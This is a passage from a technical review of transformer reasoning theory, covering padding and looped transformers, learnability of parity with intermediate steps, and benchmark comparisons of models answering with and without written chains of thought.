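The proofs construct two texts that have different correct answers but lead the model to the same output. There are only 2ᵃ possible summaries, so among more than 2ᵃ different beginnings, two must share a summary. The proofs place the same decoy tokens after both beginnings, wherever the model would attend, and choose an ending that makes the correct answers differ. The model receives identical information in both cases, so it writes the same token. With enough decoys, it writes the same entire chain for both texts and gets one answer wrong.

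Parity is easy here because one bit can record the parity of everything before the cut. Majority becomes easy if the summary can grow to log n bits, which is enough to store a count of the 1s. The bounds therefore do not apply to the log-precision transformers of the earlier theorems. They apply to real models only if those models can reliably pass on no more than a small, fixed amount of information.

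To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, the three problems at sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in line with problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and matching problems but still got about a quarter of the larger majority problems wrong.

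Growing token use does not prove that the tokens were necessary, so a second experiment turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and specified how many words of working it should write. On matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect results even at size 101. The model evidently uses more tokens than it needs when no length is specified. On majority, it often refused to count the digits one by one, so the experiment provides little evidence about that problem.

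### What blank tokens add

A model has to write its steps one after another, which is slow. Blank tokens, like the dots in the filler-token experiments, are known in advance, so the network can process them all in one pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. The new result is that they can solve every problem in TC0. Researchers already knew that they could not solve problems outside it, because padding makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper.

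In the proof, each blank checks one combination of input positions. For example, to find out whether a list of 100 numbers contains three with some property, a million blanks can each test one ordered triple, and attention then computes the fraction of tests that succeeded. Every TC0 problem can be expressed as nested questions about whether some, all or most positions meet a condition. For an input of length n, a question about k positions at once takes about nᵏ blanks.

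London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use a different construction to show that padded transformers can solve every problem in TC0. They add one blank token for each gate and each wire of a circuit, and use two transformer layers to carry out each level of the circuit. The first layer copies the outputs of earlier gates onto the wires, and the second combines them at the next gate. If each number has a fixed number of bits, padded transformers solve exactly the problems in the smaller class AC0. Unpadded ones provably solve fewer, at least when each input length may have its own weights. If the number of bits instead grows logarithmically with input length, nobody has proved that padding is necessary.

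London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on parity, with strings of 20 to 300 bits. When trained only on the final answer, none did better than guessing. The researchers then trained the padded models to predict, at the j-th blank, whether the string contained at least j 1s. These models did much better than unpadded ones, which fell to chance by 100 bits. But the unpadded models had different extra targets, the parity after each bit, so the blanks were not the only difference. As in Pfau and colleagues' experiments, the models learned to use blanks only when their training included a breakdown of the problem into parts.

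Amiri and colleagues prove that, under hard attention, no polynomial number of blanks is enough to compute parity. The TC0 results instead assume heads that can average over many positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with enough padding, softmax attention and the idealised averaging used in proofs solve the same problems, provided that the softmax can become sharper for longer inputs. Adding layers lets these transformers solve more problems, but adding width at logarithmic precision does not.

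### How far a few more layers go

In a looped transformer, the number of times the layers repeat can depend on the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that about log n repetitions are enough to recognise any regular language, which includes tracking shuffles of five cups. Their construction uses the same weights for every input length, whereas the logarithmic-depth networks that Liu and colleagues had already found for such tasks used different weights for each length.

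Without loops, 4⌈log₂n⌉ + 5 ordinary layers are enough for n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 symbols and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. The paper gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.

To see whether training finds such solutions, the researchers trained transformers on 100 million sequences of five-object shuffles, with the correct order as a target after every shuffle. They measured the longest sequence each model could track with at least 95% accuracy. Adding about five layers doubled that length. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles. For example, increasing the width from 512 to 1,024 raised the length from roughly 23 to 30. The width trend rests on just four widths, but the difference between the effects of depth and width is large.

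### One graph, four resources

Graph connectivity shows most clearly what each resource contributes. Suppose 128 points are joined by one-way links, and the question is whether a route leads from point s to point t. The input is a table with 128 × 128 entries showing the direct links. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer also gets one blank for every triple of points (i, k, j), about 2.1 million in all. Each round has two stages:

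Cₗ₊₁(i, k, j) is true if Bₗ(i, k) and Bₗ(k, j) are both true

Bₗ₊₁(i, j) is true if Cₗ₊₁(i, k, j) is true for some k

B₀ records the direct links and counts each point as connected to itself. Each round then has two stages. In the first, each blank checks whether known routes lead from i to k and from k to j. In the second, the table entry for i and j checks whether this was true for any midpoint k. B₁ therefore covers routes of up to two links, B₂ up to four, and B₇ up to 128, which is more than any route needs. The seven rounds take two layers each and the rest of the work takes 18, so an ordinary transformer could do the same with 32 layers.

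| Resource | What it adds | Connectivity with 128 points |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | One more serial step each, and a written record | A search that lists the links it follows, perhaps a few thousand tokens if each point has three links |
| Blank padding | More work at the same time | At any fixed depth, fails on large enough graphs unless TC0 is larger than theorists believe |
| Looped layers, with padding | More rounds using the same weights | 7 rounds and 2.1 million blanks |
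| More layers, with padding | More rounds, but a number fixed before training | 32 layers and 2.1 million blanks |

Written tokens and loops both add serial computation, while padding adds only parallel computation. The doubling method uses its loops efficiently because each round works on all the routes at once. Seven written tokens could not replace its seven rounds, because a transformer that writes only logarithmically many tokens stays within TC0.

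However, the number of blanks the method needs is a serious drawback. The paper calculates that 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion points, a limit it calls practically unbounded, but the method would then need about 10²⁸ blanks.

With polynomial padding and about (log n)ᵈ loops, transformers solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, which are those solvable by circuits with majority gates and a depth of about (log n)ᵈ. Together, these classes for all d make up NC, the problems that a parallel machine can solve very quickly with a polynomial number of processors. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, transformers with this much looping and padding cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits, in which each gate may depend on the one before, but transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can.

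### Loops and latent thought against written tokens

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares how many steps each method needs to evaluate a computation graph like the one for long multiplication. A chain of thought can compute one node per token, so its length grows with the number of nodes. A looped transformer, or latent thought of the kind in Coconut, can compute all the nodes at the same depth together if the network is wide enough to hold their results. The number of loops or latent steps then grows only with the depth of the graph.

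Xu and Sato prove that a transformer looped (log n)ᵏ times can solve every problem in TCᵏ, while one that writes (log n)ᵏ chain-of-thought tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. The second claim holds because the chain can be cut into (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks of log n tokens. A constant-depth circuit can compute each block, so a circuit of depth O((log n)ᵏ⁻¹) can compute the whole chain.

In Xu and Sato's experiments on connectivity problems of size 32, a looped transformer scored 95.8% with four loops and 99.0% with six. A chain of thought scored 81.4% with 16 tokens, 88.2% with 32 and 100% with 64. Each loop takes more computation than each token, because it recomputes every position instead of adding one. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still similar, since modern hardware handles the parallel work well. They tested loops rather than Coconut because loops were easier to train.

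Written tokens have an advantage over latent steps when a problem calls for random sampling, such as estimating how many settings of some switches satisfy at least one of a list of conditions. A chain of thought can draw random tokens, run many trials and record the results, whereas latent steps involve no random choice until the model outputs a token. Under a standard assumption about the value of randomness, Xu and Sato prove that only the written chain can feasibly solve some counting problems. A loop supplied with random numbers could presumably run the same trials, so the advantage comes more from the sampling than from the writing.

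For problems without randomness, earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues shows that loops can imitate a chain of thought step by step if the model has spare positions for the results. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) considers loops with limited memory, which carry over only s vectors of d numbers with p bits each. Such a model has about sdp bits of working memory however long it runs, plus a small counter. If sdp grows only as a power of log n, the model cannot solve the hardest problems in P, assuming those problems require more memory. A loop that updates a vector at every input position avoids this limit, because its memory grows with the input.

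Results from trained models are mixed. Coconut did better than written steps on one benchmark and worse on another. Zhang cites a 2025 analysis that found only marginal gains from more repetitions in a language model built to repeat its layers. The theorems show what a model could do with the extra rounds, but a trained model may not learn to use them.

Loops and tokens can also be combined. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct a model that runs its layers L times for each token, so that each token covers L steps of a simulated machine. With ten loops, a chain of 10,000 tokens shrinks to 1,000, and the context window the model needs also shrinks tenfold. The layers still run 10,000 times in a row, so the length of the visible chain no longer measures the serial computation. The construction assumes that the input is already arranged in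 the model's memory and does not count the computation needed to put it there. Zhou and Lu have not trained such a model and suspect that training would be hard, because the text would contain only every tenth state and next-token prediction would provide no targets for the nine in between.

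## When training can find the steps: results on learnability

Learnability is the question of whether training finds good weights from a feasible amount of data and computation. A proof that such weights exist does not show that training will find them. Bai and colleagues' multiplication networks had enough layers, but ordinary training never found the weights for the middle digits. Magen and colleagues point out that better training data cannot overcome a limit on expressive power, and that expressive power alone says little about whether a model can learn efficiently.

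### Finding the hidden bits

Many proofs about learnability use a version of parity in which only some bits count. The input is d random bits, and the answer is 1 if k secretly chosen positions hold an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The positions stay the same in every example, and the learner has to work out the rule from the examples.

Suppose there are eight bits and the secret positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8. For the input 10110011, the bits at those positions are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 0. Partial parities split this problem into three smaller ones:

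| Target | What it depends on | Value for 10110011 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of the first pair | Bits 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Parity of the second pair | Bits 5 and 8 | 1 |
| Answer | The two parities above | 0 |

A learner trained only on answers has to pick the right set of four positions from 70 possible sets. The parity of any other set matches the answer only half the time, so a learner that has found three of the four positions predicts no better than one that has found none. If the training data include the partial parities, each target depends on two tokens, and there are 28 pairs of input bits to consider. With 64 bits, 32 of them secret, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets but only 2,016 pairs.

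Gradient descent improves a network by following the average slope of its error over the training examples. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, cite a 2017 theorem that limits how much this slope depends on the target. If there are H possible targets, no two of them correlated, the slope's variance across targets is at most F²/H, where F limits the size of the gradients of the model's output. When the target is the parity of 32 secret bits out of 64, the slope typically differs by less than a billionth of F from one target to another, so rounding errors and the random choice of examples easily hide the difference.

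The difficulty comes from the training method as well as the problem. Each example is a linear equation in the unknown positions, so Gaussian elimination finds them from about d examples. The hardness theorem applies to learners that receive only average gradients with small errors, where the errors may be chosen to hinder learning as much as possible.

### A guarantee when the steps are supplied

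Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, gave what they describe as the first proof that a neural network can learn such a problem if its training data contain the steps. They studied a simple, very wide recurrent network trained by teacher forcing on the partial parities. To learn the parity of d/2 secret bits, this network needs a number of examples and updates that grows polynomially with d. If the training data contain only the answers, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates.

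The proof handles exposure bias by using the fact that, until its first mistake, the network receives the same input as under teacher forcing. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the error rates of all the steps, measured on correct prefixes. With 32 secret bits there are 31 steps, so an error rate of 0.1% per step gives at most 3.1% wrong answers. Unlike the formula pⁿ, this bound holds even if the errors aren't independent. But it assumes that the test problems resemble the training problems, so it doesn't cover longer ones.

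Each step also has to be easy to learn. In the proof, the resources needed to learn a step grow exponentially with the number of earlier tokens it depends on. A partial parity depends on two tokens, whereas the final answer depends directly on d/2. Recchia had argued from experiments that steps help when they are small enough, and this theorem gives a similar result for one kind of network.

Wies and colleagues extend the guarantee to every problem in P by using the values of a circuit's gates as the intermediate steps, so that each step depends on only a few earlier values. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems cannot be learned in polynomial time from answers alone, because a learner that could learn them all could also predict the output of functions that cryptographers rely on to look random.

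The researchers also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on the same parities. With 32 input bits, it learned the task easily from the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates.

### How many tokens a learner needs

Writing out every gate can take many tokens, and the training data must include them all. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) therefore proposed a measure called length complexity, the smallest number of generated tokens that lets a given type of model compute each function in a given set.

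In Malach's linear models, a threshold neuron like the one Magen and colleagues later studied outputs the next token at each step. Such a model can compute any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, and can learn to do so from chains that record the computation. The universal learning in the paper's title therefore depends on training data that already contain the intermediate steps.

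For parity, a linear model needs only about log n tokens for n bits. One way to do it is to write the number of 1s in binary, largest digit first. If the count c is between 0 and 7, three tokens are enough:

1. Write 1 if c ≥ 4. Call this digit g₁.
2. Write 1 if c − 4g₁ ≥ 2. Call this digit g₂.
3. Write 1 if c − 4g₁ − 2g₂ ≥ 1. This last digit is the parity.

If c is 5, the model writes 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that c is odd. Each token depends on every relevant bit, but the steps are easy for a linear learner because each is a simple weighted sum. Whether a step counts as small therefore depends on the learner.

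Shorter chains can also make learning harder. If each step takes the parity of up to k tokens, a chain of about n/k steps is enough to compute the parity of n relevant bits, but the computation needed to learn each step by gradient methods grows exponentially with k. For 64 relevant bits, combining tokens in pairs takes 63 steps, while combining them in groups of eight takes nine. But with groups of eight, the learner has to find the right group among about 4.4 billion possible groups of input bits, compared with 2,016 possible pairs.

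Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers to multiply two four-digit numbers. With fully written steps, it got 96.9% of new problems right, the same as a fine-tuned transformer with 7 billion parameters. However, the training set was drawn from three-quarters of all possible pairs, so this is a weak test of whether the network learned a general method.

### One rule at every step

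Malach's theory allows a different predictor at each position, so what the model learns about step 50 doesn't help with step 51. The number of training examples it needs therefore grows in proportion to the length of the chain. A real language model applies the same weights at every step, and *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its definitions.

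They start with a set of possible next-token rules, one of which, f, generates all the data. Applying f to a problem x for T steps produces a chain whose last token is the answer. The learner knows the set but not f, and it receives one of two kinds of example:

- **Without the steps:** x and the last token of the chain.
- **With the steps:** x and the whole chain.

In the test, the learner has to predict only the answer. The sample complexity is the number m of examples with which, whatever f and the distribution of problems are, the learner has at least a 1 − δ chance of getting no more than a fraction ε of new problems wrong. For tokens that are 0 or 1, Joshi and colleagues prove these upper bounds, ignoring constant factors:

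Without the steps: m = [T · D · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε

With the steps: m = [D · log T · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε

D is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. If D is 100 and T is 1,000, T · D is 100,000, while D · log₂T is about 1,000. For some sets of rules, no learner trained without the steps can do well with fewer than DT/2 examples.

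The bounds come from counting how many ways the rules can behave on the training data. When the data includes the steps, m chains contain mT prefixes, and only the rules' outputs on those prefixes matter. Without the steps, each problem could lead to any of about 2ᵀ intermediate texts, and the count has to allow for them all. Reusing one rule keeps the bound with steps low, because each chain then provides T examples of the same function instead of one example of each of T functions.

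The difference in sample complexity may matter less for real networks than these formulas suggest. If the set of rules is finite, a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of its size is enough for any T, with or without the steps. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 billion) settings, so the number of examples it needs must eventually stop growing with T. However, that limit is far too high to be useful in practice.

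The computational advantage is more robust. When the training data includes the steps, finding a suitable rule is an ordinary next-token problem, which linear programming solves in polynomial time for linear rules. If certain cryptographic problems are hard, such as inverting RSA encryption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn linear rules applied repeatedly from answers alone. Magen and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their proof uses their construction in which a single neuron simulates a circuit.

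Joshi and colleagues also use the single rule to separate the length of a program from its running time. A short program can run for a very long time, and ideally the number of examples a learner needs would be proportional to the program's length alone. They construct a set of rules that comes close to this. The set can express any program, the number of examples depends mainly on the program's length, and training with the steps takes time polynomial in the running time. Each rule has to look far back in the text with few parameters, and attention makes this possible.

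### Removing the chain length from the bound

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that when the training data includes the steps, the number of examples required need not depend on the chain's length, T. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that one might expect longer chains to require more examples, since a single wrong token spoils a chain. The bound in Hanneke et al. contains another factor that can be exponentially larger than D. Without the steps, they found that the number of examples can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the set of rules.

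Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, remove the extra factor by training several models on random resamples of the data and choosing each token by majority vote. For tokens that are 0 or 1, the number of examples needed is then proportional to (D + log(1/δ))/ε, which is the best possible. The vote works because most of the models are right at any given step, even if different models fail at different steps. For chains of 1,000 tokens and a 1% chance of failure, their formula for the number of models gives 18. A single model that fits all the training chains can still need a number of examples that grows with log T.

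All these bounds assume a procedure that finds a rule reproducing every training chain exactly. Such a procedure exists for linear rules, but nobody has shown that gradient descent finds such a rule for transformers in general. Proofs about gradient descent require tracking how the weights change, and so far they cover much simpler cases.

### Transformers trained by gradient descent

Kim and Suzuki analyse a one-layer transformer on hidden parity, with the secret bits combined in pairs as in the example above. They write bits as −1 and 1, so the parity of two bits is their product. They fix the feed-forward network in advance so that it turns the average of two values into their product. Training therefore only determines which two positions each step attends to.

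At the start, attention is spread evenly over all earlier positions. For every pair of positions, the first gradient contains the product of the two values and the target, summed over all examples. This product is always 1 for the right pair but randomly 1 or −1 for a wrong pair, so a wrong pair's terms mostly cancel out. With 100,000 examples, the right pair's sum is 100,000, while a wrong pair's is typically around 300. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with slightly more than d² examples, one large update is enough to make attention concentrate on the right pairs.

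They also prove that learning is harder without the steps, but the proven gap is small for realistic amounts of data. Learning takes one update with the steps, and the proven number without them grows only as a tiny power of d. The result also applies only when there are more than d¹¹ examples, which for 64-bit inputs is more than the number of possible inputs.

Their experiments show a clearer difference. With 64 bits, 32 of them secret, and 100,000 examples, the model trained on answers alone learned nothing. A model trained with teacher forcing solved the problem. A third model had the correct steps as targets but read its own earlier outputs, and its early mistakes kept it from ever predicting the answer. After the researchers added a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones carry useful information, it succeeded, learning the tree one level at a time. In the theory,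 this takes log₂k updates, or five for 32 secret bits.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, give the sharpest separation between what a transformer can represent and what it can learn. They consider a transformer too small for its weights to store much of the training data. They prove that one layer can represent the parity of k secret bits without intermediate steps. But if training makes only a fixed number of passes through the data, under a similar memory limit, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with k, because the learner cannot keep enough examples in memory to work out which positions are secret. The theorem does not cover much larger networks.

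When the training data includes the steps, a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the input is enough. Wen and colleagues add one secret bit at a time. In the example above, the bits 0, 1, 0 and 1 give the running parities 0, 1, 1 and 0. Given the current parity, a single input bit determines the next parity, and no other bit is related to it. The feed-forward weights pick up this correlation first, then attention concentrates on that bit, and finally the feed-forward network learns the correct output. "Sparse dependence" in the paper's title means that each token depends on very few others.

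In their experiments with four-layer transformers on 30 bits, the number of examples needed for training grew exponentially with k without the steps and linearly with them. They also found that pretrained models' attention is more concentrated when the models process written solutions to GSM8K problems. This fits the theory, but concentrated attention could accompany better reasoning without causing it.

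### A proof of length generalisation

Transformers of fixed depth can compute parity in one pass, so these theorems don't cover the problems for which written steps add expressive power. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends guarantees for gradient descent to tracking shuffles of five or more objects, a problem that is complete for NC1. The proof also covers problems longer than those in training.

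The input is a list of lines such as "b = g(a)" and "c = h(b)", where g and h are actions that change one value into another. Given the value of a, the model writes the value of b, then c, and so on. At each step it has to find the line that uses the current variable and apply the action in it. The model is a one-layer transformer with no position encoding. During training, the feed-forward network first learns to apply an action from one-step problems, and attention then learns to find the right line from two-step problems.

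How far this extends depends on the actions:

- **Rotations of a dial:** Exactly one action takes any given position to any other. After training on one and two steps, the model solves problems of up to about dᶜ steps, where d is now the number of different tokens and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1.
- **Shuffles:** Many different shuffles move an object from one given place to another. The proof guarantees only that the model can handle problems twice as long as those in training. If it then labels the longer problems itself and trains on them, it can double the length again, and about log d rounds take it to the longest possible problem.

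Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to lines that give the right value by accident. Attending to such a line does not increase the error, so training stops before attention has fully settled on the correct one. In longer problems, too much attention then goes to the many other lines. This can't be the whole explanation, because a random line gives the right value about equally often in both cases, one time in six for a six-position dial and one time in five for five shuffled objects. The feed-forward network also learns different things about the actions in the two cases.

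The format makes length generalisation easier than in most of the earlier experiments. Every variable has its own name and only one value, so the model can find the next line by matching names. The format avoids the repeated text and changing values that caused problems for Kraus and colleagues' models, and its unique names serve the same purpose as their signpost tokens.

### What the guarantees assume

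The three proofs about gradient descent leave only part of the network to be learned:

| Proof | Task | What training changes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Suzuki | Hidden parity, combined in pairs | Attention between positions | One update, slightly more than d² examples |
| Wen and colleagues | Hidden parity, one bit at a time | Attention and part of the feed-forward network | A fixed number of updates, roughly n examples for n bits |
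| Huang and colleagues | Following a chain of actions | The feed-forward network, then two of 25 blocks of the attention matrix | Polynomially many updates, using exact averages over all problems |

All three transformers have a single layer, while large language models have dozens and train all their weights together. The theorems assume that the training data contain every step, in a fixed order and without mistakes, so they don't cover human solutions, which skip steps, vary in order and sometimes contain errors. They also start from untrained networks, whereas researchers usually fine-tune models already trained on text.

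### The globality barrier

Abbe and colleagues proposed a more general way to predict which tasks a transformer can learn from random weights. They define a task's globality as the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with counts of how often each token occurs in the whole input, provide usable information about the answer. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. They conjecture that ordinary transformers can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the globality stays constant as n grows.

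The parity of all n bits has low globality because the count of 1s determines the parity. If only a secret half of the bits matter, the globality grows with n. Globality is also high when the model has to determine whether arrows connect 2n points into one large loop or two equal loops. Any n − 1 arrows look the same in both cases, so they give no information about the answer.

A scratchpad does not lower this barrier if training scores only the final answer and not the steps before it. Abbe and colleagues prove this for a version of the loop problem. The extra tokens increase what the network could compute, but the model cannot learn to use them. What it writes at first is unrelated to the answer, so the gradient provides no information about how to make it more useful.

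If the training data contain suitable steps, the relevant measure is the globality of each step given the text before it. Following a loop one arrow at a time requires only the current point and the arrow leaving it, and each partial parity requires only two tokens. Such steps overcome the barrier but do not guarantee success on longer problems, so Abbe and colleagues developed the inductive scratchpad.

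Outcome rewards also leave the steps unsupervised, but they can succeed despite the barrier because models such as R1-Zero do not start from random weights. Pretraining has already taught these models to write steps related to the answer. Easy problems can also provide a signal, as in Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem.

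## Large models measured with and without written steps

The proofs about learnability cover small networks trained on a single task, whereas large language models are trained on enormous amounts of mixed text. Outsiders can usually test only the trained model. The standard experiment asks a model the same questions twice, once letting it write steps and once making it answer immediately.

### Gains mostly in mathematics

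By 2024, more than 100 papers had reported this comparison, and Sprague and colleagues pooled their results in *To CoT or not to CoT?* According to Kurtulush, they found that chain of thought helped mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning, both in those papers and in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, questions with an equals sign in the text or in the model's response accounted for 95% of the total gain.

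In 2026, Kurtulush made the same comparison with three open models, using 800 questions from each benchmark and all 164 from HumanEval. For most direct answers, the limit was 32 or 64 tokens, too few to write out much working. With steps, the limit was 2,048. Each cell gives accuracy without steps, then with them:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
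| MATH | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Kurtulush had expected written steps to lower scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but they did not. The only clear drop was in the smallest model's score on HumanEval, and Kurtulush does not explain it. Direct answers on HumanEval could run to 256 tokens, so the comparison there is between writing code immediately and explaining it first.

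To see whether serial depth explains the gains, Kurtulush sorted the mathematics problems by the number of steps they seemed to need, counting equations in MATH and calculator operations in GSM8K. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Estimated steps | MATH, direct | MATH, with steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
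| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Direct answering gets much worse as problems require more steps, while accuracy with written steps hardly changes. The last GSM8K row covers only 14 problems, but the MATH figures come from larger groups. The paper reports a similar decline for HumanEval, but that result is best ignored because the direct scores by depth average about 16%, while the same model scores 62.2% in the main results.

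Written steps still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Memorised answers therefore do not explain the gap. The largest model's score without steps fell from 39.9% on GSM8K to 30.4% on GSM-Symbolic, so it may have memorised some of the original answers.

### A weak link to the lower bounds

Kurtulush derived these predictions from Chen and colleagues' lower bound for multi-layer transformers, but the data do not test that bound. The bound guarantees failure only on astronomically long prompts, and the prompts tested had a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. Kurtulush acknowledges this, and also that the results fit a simpler explanation in which any extra computation at test time helps.

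The paper labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", meaning that they are among the hardest problems in P. That label cannot apply to a finite set of questions, because a large enough table could hold all the answers. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the length of the input, and a school word problem with two to eight steps has a fixed length.

Accumulated errors could also explain the pattern in the table, without any limit on depth. If a model carries out each operation inside a single pass with 80% reliability, its accuracy will fall with every added operation, even if it has layers to spare. Tomlinson and colleagues' experiment is closer to the theorems because it increased the size of the same three problems, although only up to 101.

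### The "Deterministic Horizon"

Written steps do not make models reliable at every length. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and asked for a series of swaps between neighbours that would produce a target order. For example, turning CAB into ABC takes two swaps, through ACB. Swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order always leads to the target in the fewest moves, so the hard part is keeping track of the row.

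GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. The "horizon", the number of swaps at which accuracy falls to 50%, ranged from 19 for Qwen2.5 7B to 31 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Newer models have since replaced all twelve that were tested.

Guo and colleagues describe the decline with a version of pⁿ in which each step is less reliable than the one before. The chance of completing m steps without an error is at most:

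exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/2L)

Here ε₀ is the initial error rate and γ/L is how much it rises per step. The values fitted to GPT-4o are 2% and 0.1 percentage points, so the error rate reaches 5% by step 30 and the curve crosses 50% at about 22 steps.

The formula fits the data well, but its parameter values were chosen to match the same accuracy curve, so the fit is not an independent test. It also does not establish why errors become more common. Eight items never need more than 28 swaps, so puzzles that need more must have 12 or 16 items. Longer rows may therefore cause some of the acceleration.

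Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to a limit on how much information attention can carry, but they accept that the limit in their theorem is not what stops the models. The theorem allows a model of roughly GPT-4o's presumed size about 18,425 bits, while the order of 16 items takes only 44. They propose that attention becomes too spread out as the text grows. The spreading they measured accounts for about 11% of the rise in errors that their formula requires. They attribute the rest to a second effect they did not measure, and describe a rigorous link between the theorem and the error formula as an open problem.

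Their evidence for an "architectural ceiling" is that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct traces raised accuracy on the longer puzzles by only 0.9 points, but one unsuccessful training run cannot establish a ceiling. Code World Model, also a transformer, tracked five variables correctly 90% of the time after 128 shuffles when Rahmani supplied the program lines, and GPT-5 added up lists of more than 2,000 numbers in tests by Sinha and colleagues. Both tasks require exact tracking well past 31 steps, though with less to remember at each step.

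The study also cannot show that long reasoning stops helping, because it never made the models answer directly. Encouraging them to reason for longer raised their scores by about a point. Accuracy fell as the problems got longer, but this doesn't show that writing more about the same problem lowers accuracy. Letting the models call an exact solver, which did the tracking for them, raised accuracy on puzzles of more than 20 swaps from 17–42% to 76–94%, so using a solver is good practical advice.

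### What current models can do without steps

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. In experiments in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt used time horizons as a common scale for measuring models on problems they had to answer immediately, as in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*.

*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, extended the approach to more than 30 benchmarks and estimated GPT-5.5's direct-answering horizon at 3 minutes. It predicted that the best models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

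That estimate is shaky, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks and the suite has few long problems. The ordinary calculation gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would solve none of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9 minutes. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to about an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for Astra, using mathematics alone.

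Scores on the individual benchmarks are more informative, since they need no imaginary problems:

| Answered directly | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM1K) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
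| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra had a different prompt, with instructions not to plan or check anything, which may account for part of the improvement. But the largest differences are probably too big for the prompt to explain. Astra made no mistakes on the lookups, even with ten in a row.

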